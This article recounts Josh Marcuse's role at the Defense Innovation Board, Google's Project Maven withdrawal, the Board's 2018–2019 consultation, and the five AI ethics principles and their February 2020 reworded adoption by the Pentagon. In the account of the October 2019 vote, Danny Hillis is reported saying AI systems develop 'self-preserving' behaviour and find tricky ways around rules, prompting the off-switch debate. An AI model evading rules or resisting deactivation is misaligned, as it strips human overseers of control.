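# Josh Marcuse and the Defense Innovation Board's AI ethics principles for the Pentagon

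## Marcuse, the Defense Innovation Board and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, 2016 to 2018

Josh Marcuse is an American technology executive and former defence official. From 2016 to 2020 he was executive director of the Defense Innovation Board (DIB, or the Board), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense (DoD) on technology. The Department, also called the Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since 2025. In 2018 and 2019 the Board wrote five principles for the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) by the US military: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department adopted a reworded version in February 2020. Marcuse ran the staff who worked on the project. Shortly before it began, he had argued in public with Google engineers who did not want to work on military AI. He joined Google in the spring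 of 2020.

Before joining the Pentagon, Marcuse was a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations and an associate at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, according to GovCon Wire's *Former DIB Exec Director Joshua Marcuse to Join Google's Public Sector Business* (2020). He also worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At the Pentagon he became senior adviser for policy innovation in the policy office, and he also worked in the office for personnel and readiness. Wash100, an award scheme for government contracting, dates his start as the board's executive director to 2016. While in that role, he also advised the Deputy Chief Management Officer on innovation, including machine learning and AI, according to the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Joshua Marcuse photo and bio*.

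In a later biography, *Joshua Marcuse*, the Council on Foreign Relations says he "led the Department's effort to develop and adopt ethical principles" for AI. That is a large claim because his post carried no vote.

### The Board

Ashton Carter, the last defence secretary of the Obama administration, founded the Board in 2016 because he thought the Pentagon was falling behind in information technology. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most of the other members came from technology firms and universities. They included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Marne Levine of Instagram, Milo Medin of Google, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the Caltech engineer Richard Murray. J. Michael McQuade came from United Technologies, a large defence contractor.

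The Board could only advise. Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), the Secretary of Defense and the deputy secretary "may act upon" its recommendations but did not have to. Members served without pay and had to give advice free from conflict of interest. A Pentagon employee, the Designated Federal Officer, had to attend every meeting, approve every agenda and adjourn a meeting if the rules or the public interest required it. The charter does not mention an executive director.

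The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2018) for 17 January show what Marcuse did in that role. His name comes first in a list of nine non-voting staff. After the Designated Federal Officer opened the session, Marcuse introduced the members, explained the agenda and brought on the speakers one by one, then handed over to Schmidt and the members to discuss four draft recommendations. In public he acted as a host, and whatever influence he had on the substance of the Board's advice came through staff work, which minutes barely record.

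The Board drew criticism for putting business leaders in close contact with a customer. Bandler, Tsui and Burke (2019), in *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon*, an investigation for ProPublica and Fortune, reported that Roma Laster, then the Board's Designated Federal Officer, raised a concern about Jeff Bezos of Amazon. On 8 August 2017 she warned the chief of staff to the new defence secretary, James Mattis, that Bezos was about to join the Board without completing the background check for a security clearance. Mattis had planned to swear Bezos in personally at Amazon's headquarters, but the Pentagon cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Mattis still met Bezos that day, and Amazon's executives argued for moving the Pentagon's computing to the cloud.

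Laster also questioned a directive from Mattis that let Board members travel widely and talk to almost anyone in the Department. Three members worked directly or indirectly for Google at the time. According to Laster's later grievance, Schmidt threatened to take the matter to Mattis, and a superior told Laster never to speak to Schmidt again. The Department removed Laster from the Board in November 2017, and the grievance failed.

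The Department disputed part of this, saying that Schmidt's privileges were "no more and no less" than they had been under Carter. A former press secretary speaking for Mattis said that members needed full access to do their job. Amazon said it had understood that Bezos did not need a clearance. A Pentagon spokeswoman, quoted in FedScoop's *Bezos was up for a Defense Innovation Board spot*, said that some members of defence advisory committees needed clearances and others did not, but she did not comment directly on this Board. The investigation concerned access and procurement, not AI ethics. But the Department later asked the same Board, under the same chairman, for rules on a technology that Google hoped to sell.

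### Project Maven and the employees' letter

By the time Laster left the Board, Google was already working on a Pentagon AI programme, Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, had created it in April 2017 with the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which called on the Department of Defense to "move much faster" in adopting AI. Maven's first task was to analyse drone video. Analysts could view and catalogue only about 15 per cent of it, Work later said in remarks published in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. The programme would use machine learning to recognise objects in the footage and flag them for a person to examine. The Department said it would focus first on 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. Officials could use the results to develop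 targets for strikes.

Google won its share of the work in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal, and kept quiet about it until press reports in March 2018. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google executives described the contract as worth $9 million, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Bandler and colleagues later put the subcontract at $17 million.

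Thousands of employees then signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, which IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reprinted, opens with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military could easily use the software for those tasks after delivery. They did not accept that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement made Google's any better. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote. They also worried that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire. They demanded that Google cancel Maven and adopt an enforceable policy that neither it nor its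 contractors would ever build warfare technology.

Academics backed them in an open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and nearly a dozen Google employees resigned. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Work on it would continue until March 2019, and the company did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts. Greene's reason was that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to staff accounts in Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). A week later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons, but it removed the pledge in 2025 and opened its models to classified military use a year later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on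 military contracts*.

### Marcuse's reply to the engineers

Marcuse answered the protest at the Defense One Tech Summit in Washington on 26 June 2018, a date that The Washington Times (2018) confirms. He spoke after Work, who told the conference that Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". Work said that Maven's founders had picked the least objectionable use of AI they could think of, and that while its data might one day contribute to someone's death, it might also save 500 lives. In C4ISRNET's *Why Google's Project Maven pullout is a moral hazard* (2018), Work says those 500 could be Americans, allies or innocent civilians.

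MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, published the fullest report of Marcuse's remarks. He began with the engineers who objected, saying they "should be active participants in making sure that ethics and safety" came first, as with "every other weapon system". He said Americans had applied humanitarian law to earlier military technology and would continue to do so.

This is a real answer to an engineer who fears that the software will be biased or badly tested, because people who know how a classifier fails are well placed to set limits on its use. But the letter's signatories wanted Google out of warfare technology altogether, and helping to make a weapon safer does not meet an objection to making it at all. It also does not meet their point about delivery, because an engineer who improves the software before the handover has no more say over what the military then does with it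 than one who stayed away. Google was defending Maven as "non-offensive", yet Marcuse, a Pentagon official, discussed the dispute in terms of weapon systems, which is closer to the protesters' view than to their managers'.

He then said that democracies that respect privacy and civil liberty would have to defend themselves against rivals "who see the world very differently". He argued that people should therefore stop asking "How will this one weapon system be used?" and ask how societies like America's would use AI to compete with those that do not share their values. This argument comes closest to meeting the objection, because it gives a reason for building military AI at all. If refusing to build it leaves the technology to an authoritarian state, then refusing has victims too, and someone who signs a letter of refusal ought to consider them.

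But the argument needs more premises than Marcuse supplied. One is that Google's help in particular mattered. Schmidt had told Mattis a year earlier that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months, which at least suggests that Google was the best company to have helping. Another is that Maven was part of the contest with rival states, though its immediate target was the Islamic State. The signatories had said that Google, with billions of users around the world, should not build military AI, but they had not said that the United States should go without it. One can accept everything Marcuse said about democracies and still think that a different company should do the work. Even *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), a commentary published four days earlier by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, called in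 its title for help with only "some" of it.

Marcuse aimed the rest of his remarks at the Pentagon. He argued that defence research had produced much of the technology Silicon Valley is built on, and that the Department had "an innovation adoption problem" rather than a problem with invention. Companies, he said, released new products in a fraction of the time it took officials to write a requirement. He did not want to "show up with a dumb weapon on a smart battlefield".

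This diagnosis has decent support. At the Board's meeting in January, Sharon Woods of the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's in-house team of software engineers, had described programme officers who were more comfortable with a project costing tens of millions of dollars over two or three years than with a cheap one that could deliver in six months. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Blair, a drone operator, had said that the country was good at inventing things and poor at institutionalising them. But none of this addresses the employees' objection, because someone who thinks the product should not exist has no reason to want the Pentagon to buy it faster. The diagnosis is also in some tension with Marcuse's own appeal to safety, because testing is one of the things that takes time.

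Marcuse's last argument was that officials in Washington who put off a decision spare themselves a hard question in Congress or a budget cut, while troops go into battle without the equipment they need. He said the Department was "shipping risk from the cubicle to the foxhole" rather than reducing it. This is a good point about incentives, and it applies to radios or body armour as much as to AI. But rushing an unreliable system into the field also endangers troops, and Marcuse offered no estimate of either danger. He also did not address the concern in the letter, because he described the risk to American troops and the signatories were worried about "potentially lethal outcomes" for those under the drones. Work at least considered both groups in his remark about innocent civilians.

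### The request of July 2018

Two weeks after the summit, on 11 July, the Board held its quarterly public meeting in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. Marcuse reported on Pentagon agencies' progress on the Board's earlier recommendations, according to Ferdinando (2018), in *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*. Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley outpost, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, announced that the Department was asking the Board to help develop AI principles for defence, together with "multiple stakeholders".

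Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, explicitly attributes the request to the Google protest, arguing that the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's talent, feared more such resistance and wanted to demonstrate its commitment to ethics. C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018), written the day after the meeting, made the same connection more cautiously. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) instead traces the request to the Department's AI strategy, which went to Congress in June 2018 and made leadership in military ethics a goal. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the dates.

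If Klare is right, the engineers who refused to take part helped bring about the ethics project that Marcuse wanted them to join, which complicates what he had told them. They did not stop Maven, which continued without Google. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported in 2026 that the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System is now in use across the Department.

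Schmidt, by then a technical adviser to Alphabet's board, still led the Defense Innovation Board when it took on the request. The Board was to propose principles for both combat and non-combat AI, and the Department would decide what to do with them. In October 2018 Marcuse said that work had begun in July on orders from Mattis. Harris (2018) reported in *Defense Innovation Board to Establish AI Ethical Practices; Joshua Marcuse Quoted* that the Board planned to finish within nine months. It voted on its proposal in October 2019, fifteen months after the request.

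## How the Board consulted the public and experts, 2018 to 2019

Marcuse set out the plan at the Board's quarterly meeting on 10 October 2018. According to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018), the Board would hold open meetings across the country and roundtables for academics, companies and international groups. Marcuse promised to include "AI skeptics, department critics" and leading engineers who had never worked with the Pentagon. He expected disagreement and said "a robust contest of ideas should generate new insight". He was reading out what became the Board's official description of the project, so these aims may be more the Board's than his own.

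In January 2019, at a forum sponsored by the news site Defense One, Marcuse gave a more practical reason. Americans who know how to work with AI, he said, have the right to choose not to. *Caught in the Middle With AI*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes him as saying, "If this is not an ethics-first approach, we will lose." The people he most needed to win over had already refused to help, and a document that only restated Pentagon policy was unlikely to change their minds.

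### The public sessions

The Board planned three pairs of meetings, each with a closed roundtable for invited experts and a public listening session where anyone could speak. The first pair was to be at Harvard, and Inside Defense announced the listening session for 23 January 2019. That session never took place because the federal government had shut down. The Board had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before holding a public meeting, and the journal's office was closed. Only the roundtable went ahead, on 22 January, according to the supporting document to the Board's *AI Principles*.

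This explains why the Board counts two public sessions and some press reports count three. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* lists Harvard as a public session, and Ignatius's column *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers* calls the roundtable itself a "public meeting". About a dozen experts attended the roundtable, including some strong critics of US military actions. They discussed privacy, how to hold people accountable for what an AI system does, and whether to accept a less powerful algorithm if it can explain its results.

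Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hosted the second roundtable on 13 March and the first real public session the next day. Stanford hosted a public session on 25 April and a roundtable on 26 April, which the Board split in two because so many experts wanted to attend. The Board streamed both public sessions online and published transcripts.

At Stanford about two dozen people spoke, for up to five minutes each. Charles Allen, the Pentagon's deputy general counsel for international affairs, opened with the Department's case. According to C4ISRNET (2019), he argued that the law of war already covers AI. If software helps with an attack, he said, the rules on attacks still apply, and so do general principles such as distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians. He added that if a technology advances the values behind that law, using it is more ethical than refraining. His example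 was Project Maven, whose software finds objects in drone footage. He said this lets analysts search more footage, and that commanders who can better identify civilians can take steps to avoid harming them.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected that a precise weapon does not help if it is aimed at the wrong person, and that in irregular warfare people find it harder than ever to decide who is a combatant. Allen's conclusion depends on the software identifying combatants correctly, which is a separate matter from the weapon's precision.

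Marta Kosmyna spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes fully autonomous weapons. She said that nobody could tell whether the programmer, the commander or the machine would be responsible for a wrongful killing. She also argued that semi-autonomous systems could provide the accuracy that defenders of autonomy promise. This is a strong reply to the case for weapons that choose their own targets, but it does not apply to Allen's main example, Maven, which flags objects for a person to examine. One could therefore accept both arguments.

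Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, challenged the argument from competition that Marcuse had used against the Google engineers. Walsh told the Board that AI is easy to copy, so the United States would not keep its technical lead and should expect to face autonomous weapons itself. In a written comment, he added that other countries' use of chemical weapons does not oblige America to use them. The comparison has some force, but a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder for inspectors to verify, since a legal weapon and an illegal one might differ only in their software.

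Some speakers wanted the military to move faster. Peter Dixon, a former marine who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan and whose company received Pentagon money, asked whether more civilians would die from "a lack of information or from information". Bow Rodgers, a Vietnam veteran who ran a start-up accelerator, hoped that AI would help with friendly fire and the difficulty of telling targets apart in combat.

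Others cared more about how systems fail. Amanda Askell of OpenAI described how a navigation system in conditions unlike any it had processed before could steer vehicles into foreign territory and start an unintended conflict. Herb Lin, a Stanford professor, worried that people trust computers too much. He wanted military systems to report how confident they were, and sometimes to report "I have no idea what I'm doing here".

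### The written submissions

The Board took written comments until 30 September 2019 and received almost 200 pages. The Board's *Public Comments* (2019), dated 2 October, lists 17 submissions. Several came from employees of defence contractors and consultancies, including Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton. Brian Michelson, who gave his affiliation only as the private sector, warned that being "overly risk averse" in research would create strategic risks. An engineering manager at Snap sent a short story in which military AI enslaves humanity. Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman, of Quartz Smith Strategies, complained that the Board appeared to have no Hispanic or Black members, although racial minorities made up as much as 40 per cent of the armed forces.

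The most detailed list of requests came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Its *FLI Comments to DIB on AI Principles for Defense* (2019), dated 4 March, made 11 recommendations. The institute wanted testers to try to get targeting systems to give unethical advice, for instance by presenting a scenario in which fighters fire rockets from a school. It asked for regular training of operators in machine ethics and AI safety, and for higher standards of explainability in weapons than elsewhere. It also wanted the Pentagon to keep a central inventory of its AI systems, open to the Department's inspector general and to committees of Congress. The institute reasoned that front-line units might otherwise use a system in ways its designers never planned.

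The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, asked for firmer limits. It said operators should have "practical control" over every AI-equipped weapon, and that a weapon that lost contact with its operators should disarm itself or return to base. It also wanted people to remain fully in control of nuclear command and launch systems, and the United States to propose negotiations on a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law of war places duties on people, who cannot pass them to a machine, and that some systems may therefore have to work at "human speed". It did not oppose new military technology as such.

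### The closed part of the process

The Board did much of its work out of public view. In August 2018 the Department formed a working group on ethics, which met 13 times and included members from about 25 defence organisations and officials from partner countries. The Board also interviewed dozens of outside specialists. According to its main report, *AI Principles*, it ran a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses in a plan, and a tabletop exercise. It used both to test the principles in policy scenarios and against current intelligence about how AI might be used in war. By the Board's count, more than 100 experts inside and outside government contributed.

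Critics did attend the closed meetings. The supporting document lists 38 roundtable participants, including Kosmyna, Suchman, Neil Davison of the Red Cross and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association. Only four of the 38 held academic posts in philosophy or ethics, while at least nine worked for technology companies or AI laboratories, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

The Board was closer still to the industry. Simonite (2019), in *A Tech Group Suggests Limits for the Pentagon's Use of AI*, noted that its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Carnegie Mellon, which hosted the second pair of meetings, had Pentagon contracts, and its vice president for research, Michael McQuade, was the Board member who presented the principles. Firms that hoped to sell AI to the Pentagon had a say at every stage, while the people American weapons are used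 against had at most a few advocates. None of this shows that anyone shaped the principles to suit a company.

A bigger weakness was that the public seems to have had no chance to comment on the draft principles, only on military AI in general. VentureBeat had reported in April that a draft would appear in July, but Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* (2019) describes the document as released on 31 October, a month after comments closed and on the day of the vote. By contrast, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" the draft in a special session, and the Board refined its recommendations after they pointed out possible problems for operations.

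### The vote of 31 October 2019

The Board met at Georgetown University in Washington. Seven voting members attended in person and five by phone. The organisers counted 335 in-person registrations and 142 people watching online. The principles were the last of six items put to a vote and were scheduled for half an hour.

McQuade presented the principles. The Board had cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. McQuade said that members had heard every kind of view, including from "people who believe there is no ethical use of AI", according to *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

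According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, the discussion "swirled around" the off switch question. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who had joined by phone, argued that AI systems develop behaviour their designers cannot predict, some of it "self-preserving", and that such systems had found tricky ways around rules he had set. He wanted the text to state plainly that a person could turn a system off. Milo Medin of Google told reporters afterwards that separate hardware could supervise the software and block forbidden actions. Schmidt, McQuade, Medin and three other members joined the debate, which technical difficulties made harder. The members amended the "governable" principle and then passed all five principles unanimously.

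Marcuse introduced the members and the agenda after the Designated Federal Officer opened the meeting. After the vote, he briefed the members on how the Department was carrying out their earlier advice. He then moderated the public comments, which came too late to affect the vote, and told speakers that they had two minutes each and that members could not respond. Most speakers raised subjects other than the principles, such as contracts, Chinese investment or the withdrawal from Syria, though one asked how to avoid racial bias in facial recognition.

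### What became of the requests

The Future of Life Institute had asked the Board to keep a phrase from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The first principle uses almost the same words and extends them to all military AI. The Board could easily grant this request because the Pentagon had already accepted the wording for weapons. The principle also makes people responsible for what AI systems do, which partly answers Kosmyna, but it doesn't specify which people.

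In its twelve recommendations, the Board asked the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's new AI office, to classify uses of AI by risk rather than calling for the inventory the institute wanted. A classification could help officials identify which kinds of system need more scrutiny, but it would not give Congress a list of existing systems.

Lin had more success. According to the supporting document, AI systems doing risky work "need to know when they do not know something", and should then ask a person for guidance or stop. But none of the five principles includes this requirement, so the Department could adopt all five without it.

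The Arms Control Association got part of what it wanted. The amended principle calls for a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not require a weapon to shut down merely because it has lost contact with its operators. A footnote gives a reason for not requiring a complete off switch on every system: the military already uses some weapons without AI that it cannot turn off or recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". Neither the principles nor the recommendations mention nuclear weapons, and the Board proposed research into possible commitments between nations instead of treaty talks.

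### Marcuse's part

According to his Council on Foreign Relations biography, Marcuse led the Department's effort to develop and adopt the principles. That is a fair description of his role in the consultation, since he announced the project, argued for it in public and ran the staff who organised it. The staff also surveyed existing sets of AI principles and took part in the early development of the Board's own.

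Schmidt gave the project to the Board's science and technology subcommittee, and the supporting document attributes the text to the subcommittee's members and to Heather Roff, an outside researcher attached to the Board for the project. McQuade presented the result, Hillis pressed for the main change that day, and the members voted. Marcuse may have had more influence than this suggests, for instance over whom to invite, but the published account does not separate his work from his staff's. The project was the Board's rather than the Department's, since the Board's report states that it "does not speak for DoD".

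One passage of the report sounds like Marcuse. It concludes that the Department is "a deeply ethical organization" because of the commitment of "the women and men" who serve in it. At the October 2018 meeting, Marcuse had said he had seen how committed "the women and men who work in the department" were to ethical standards. This does not prove he wrote the conclusion, and the members may well have agreed with him. But he made that remark three months before the first roundtable, when the Board had not yet heard from most of the critics he had promised to invite.

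## The five principles and their adoption, October 2019 to February 2020

The text that the Defense Innovation Board passed on 31 October 2019 uses a very broad definition of AI. In its main report, the Board defines AI as any "information processing techniques and technologies used to perform a goal-oriented task", together with the means to reason about that task. This covers machine learning and older expert systems, which follow rules written by people. The Board chose the definition because it fits what the Department of Defense had called AI for 40 years.

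The Board also distinguished AI from autonomy. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A weapon can do that without AI. The Board's supporting document gives the example of Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two anti-radar drones that the United States cancelled in the 1980s. Conversely, most military AI has nothing to do with weapons. Software that recommends officers for promotion or predicts when an engine will fail falls outside the directive.

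The principles apply to all of these uses, in combat and outside it. They add to the Law of War and Directive 3000.09 without replacing either. The Board noted that the Law of War does not cover every situation where the Department might use AI, and that the Department had no formal ethics framework for its non-combat work. The principles therefore add most in places like personnel offices, which had fewer rules. The principles are goals rather than rules, and the Board expected some to override others in some contexts.

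### Responsible, equitable, traceable and reliable

Under the responsible principle, people should use "appropriate levels of judgment" and are responsible for how the Department develops, deploys and uses AI, and for the outcomes. The Defense Innovation Board reasoned that an AI system is a tool with no legal or moral agency, so nobody can pass responsibility to it. The Board's supporting document describes three layers of responsibility. Those who design, buy and test a system are responsible for that work, and commanders and operators are responsible for how they use it in war. Afterwards, the military can hold its own members to account, and the United States can be held responsible as a state under international law.

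A commander can be responsible in this sense only if she knows enough about how the system behaves, so the duty includes training. The Board also worried that the government's practice of shielding some contractors from liability might encourage them to take more risks. It quoted a US delegation to arms talks in 2016, which had argued that the appropriate level of judgment depends on factors such as the weapon's task and how close civilians are, but the Board did not settle the question itself.

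Under the equitable principle, the Department should take "deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the military does not want its fights to be fair. It expected the principle to matter more outside combat, for instance if the services trained a promotion system on biased records. It cited a court ruling against Idaho, which had used a formula with flawed data to allocate disability benefits. It wanted military staff to have a way to dispute the results such tools produce about them. However, the Board wanted targeting systems to be biased towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. The principle does not specify how to measure bias or how much is unacceptable.

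Under the traceability principle, the technical experts who build and examine a system should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. The Board suggested datasheets that record where data came from, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. It also suggested logs of who used a system and why, and regular tests with hypothetical cases to reveal bias or brittleness. The principle does not require commanders or operators to understand the system, although the Board's account of responsibility depends on their understanding it.

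Under the reliability principle, a system needs an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and the Department should test its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life. The principle sets no acceptable rate of failure. Testing is hard for systems that keep learning, because their behaviour can change afterwards. The Board conceded that adequate testing of many interacting systems "may in fact be impossible". It wanted the amount of testing to depend on the stakes, with perhaps no assurance at all where nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk.

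### Governable

Under the governable principle, a system should be able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". Such harm can include damage to the Department's own communications and infrastructure. There should also be a means of "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" for deployed systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

The Board allowed automatic deactivation mainly because of speed. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the main question in the members' debate seemed to be whether weapons would have to be slow enough for a person to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. If software defends a network against an attack that lasts less than a second, an operator cannot switch it off in time. The supporting document adds, more generally, that people cannot be "in the loop" all the time because of the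 number of interactions and the time and cost involved.

Because of the word "or", a system with only an automatic cut-off satisfies the principle even if nobody can switch it off by hand, so Hillis did not get the plain guarantee he had asked for. An automatic cut-off must recognise that something has gone wrong, and the fault that makes a system misbehave might also disable the part that should detect it. The separate supervising hardware that Medin described would reduce this danger, but the principle does not require it.

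The Defense Innovation Board named escalation because rival countries' systems could react to each other faster than officials can follow, leaving leaders too little time to find a way out of a crisis. The Board calls the possible result a "flash war". It modelled its safeguard on the circuit breaker that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices reach a set threshold. A military version might limit the force a system can use, disconnect cyber systems from one another or require several layers of authorisation. It makes sense to name this danger separately, because systems could cause an escalation that nobody wanted even if each worked exactly as designed, and an engineer who looked only for malfunctions would miss that.

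Another problem is that interruptions can distort what a system learns while in use. The Board cited research showing that reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards, can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions. It also reprinted guidance from the Department's Law of War manual that people who use autonomous weapons must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These may include building the weapon to deactivate itself after a certain time, a measure the principle does not specify.

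### An illustration: flagging vehicles in drone video

The following example does not come from the Board. Suppose the Air Force has software that flags possible military trucks in drone video. An analyst checks each flag, and a commander decides what to do about it.

To meet the responsible principle, the Air Force would decide in advance who approves the software, who checks its flags and who can order a strike. An analyst who has two seconds for each flag may not exercise much judgment, but the principle sets no minimum amount. To meet the equitable principle, engineers would check whether the software mistakes farm lorries for military trucks more often in one region than in another, perhaps because it was trained mostly on footage from elsewhere.

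Traceability would mean keeping records of the footage, the people who labelled it and the version of the software that produced each flag. After a mistaken strike, investigators could work out whether the label, the software or the analyst was at fault. For reliability, the Air Force would state the conditions in which it had tested the software, such as daylight over desert. A unit that wanted to use the software over snowy forest would need new tests first.

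A governable version would warn the analyst when the video looked unlike anything in the tests. The analyst or an automatic monitor could shut the program down if it began to flag every car on a road. The flags could lead to escalation if they went straight to another program that put missile batteries on alert, because a rival might detect the alert and respond. The designers would then need a way to cut the link between the two programs quickly.

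### The twelve recommendations

The Board attached twelve recommendations, which it meant to be useful whatever principles the Department chose. Under the three on governance, the JAIC would propose how to make the principles official policy and later assess how well the Department applied them, and a senior steering committee would report to the deputy secretary. In two on the workforce, the Board called for AI training at every level and support for AI engineering as a discipline. Four concern research and discussion on subjects including deterrence, escalation and the reproducibility of AI results. In two on testing, the Board called for better test methods and for benchmarks that compare systems with human performance.

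In the remaining recommendation, on risk management, the Defense Innovation Board asked the JAIC to create a taxonomy of AI uses based on their ethical, safety and legal risks. The board wanted officials to adopt mature technology rapidly for low-risk uses, and to apply more caution and scrutiny if the technology was immature or if failure could have serious consequences. A tool that suggests targets would therefore face much stricter demands than one that sorts invoices, though the same five principles would apply to both.

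Brookings called this one of the Board's "most thoughtful and most consequential recommendations". That seems right, because the principles use words like "appropriate" throughout, and a taxonomy could define those words for each class of system. But the Board did not draft the classes, which left the hardest judgments to the JAIC.

### The Department's version

Tucker (2020) reported on 18 February, in *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI*, that the Department's policy would closely follow the Board's draft. Mark Esper, who had succeeded Mattis as defence secretary, then signed a memorandum adopting the principles. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Dana Deasy, the Department's chief information officer, announced the decision on 24 February at a Pentagon briefing with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the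 director of the JAIC.

The Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Esper, Deasy and Schmidt. Schmidt said the decision showed other countries that the United States was "committed to ethics". Marcuse does not appear in the release or in the main press reports of the briefing, and he seems to have made no public statement on the adoption at the time.

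The Department kept the five headings but changed the text under each of them.

| Principle | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | Department of Defense, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: who | "Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" | "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Responsible: for what | "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "development, deployment, and use" |
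| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
| Traceable | "technical experts possess an appropriate understanding" | "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" |
| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable: harm | "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption" | "detect and avoid unintended consequences" |
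| Governable: deactivation | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" |

Shanahan told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the new text kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). This is a fair description of some of the changes, such as the Department's use of "will", which one would expect when it adopts as policy the advice of a board that could only write "should".

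The loss of "outcomes" matters more. If everyone uses a tested system correctly and it still picks out the wrong people, the Board's text makes someone responsible for that result. Under the Department's text, officials could argue that they were responsible only for using the system properly and had done so. The Law of War still applies to them, but it does not cover a promotion system that ruins someone's career. The change from "human beings" to "DoD personnel" also narrows the duty, since contractors build many of these systems and are not Department staff.

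The Department's "minimize" is weaker than the Board's "avoid", but the practical difference is small. Both versions require only "deliberate steps", and the Board had written that every system contains some bias. The Department also dropped the condition that the bias must harm someone, which broadens its duty.

Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" changes what testers have to measure. An effective system does its job in the conditions it was built for, while a robust one keeps working when conditions shift or an enemy tries to fool it. The Board had listed both dangers among its main concerns. Security testing may catch some deliberate attacks, but it would not reveal problems caused by changing conditions, such as fog interfering with a camera.

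Shanahan said the Department went further than the Board on traceability, because "relevant personnel" is broader than "technical experts". The new wording can include commanders and analysts, whom the Board's text left out.

The deactivation clause is harder to judge. Navy Times reported that the change might be contentious because the Board's wording was a compromise. The Department's text does not specify whether a person or a machine deactivates the system, so it seems to permit whatever the Board's text permitted. "Unintended behavior" logically includes unintended escalation, but an engineer who reads the new text has no reminder to look for escalation between systems that are each working properly.

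### Criticism and replies

Lucy Suchman, who had taken part in the Board's consultation, worried in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" that might make military AI look ethical without changing much. She also said the word "appropriate" is "open to a lot of interpretations". The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) made the same complaint about that word.

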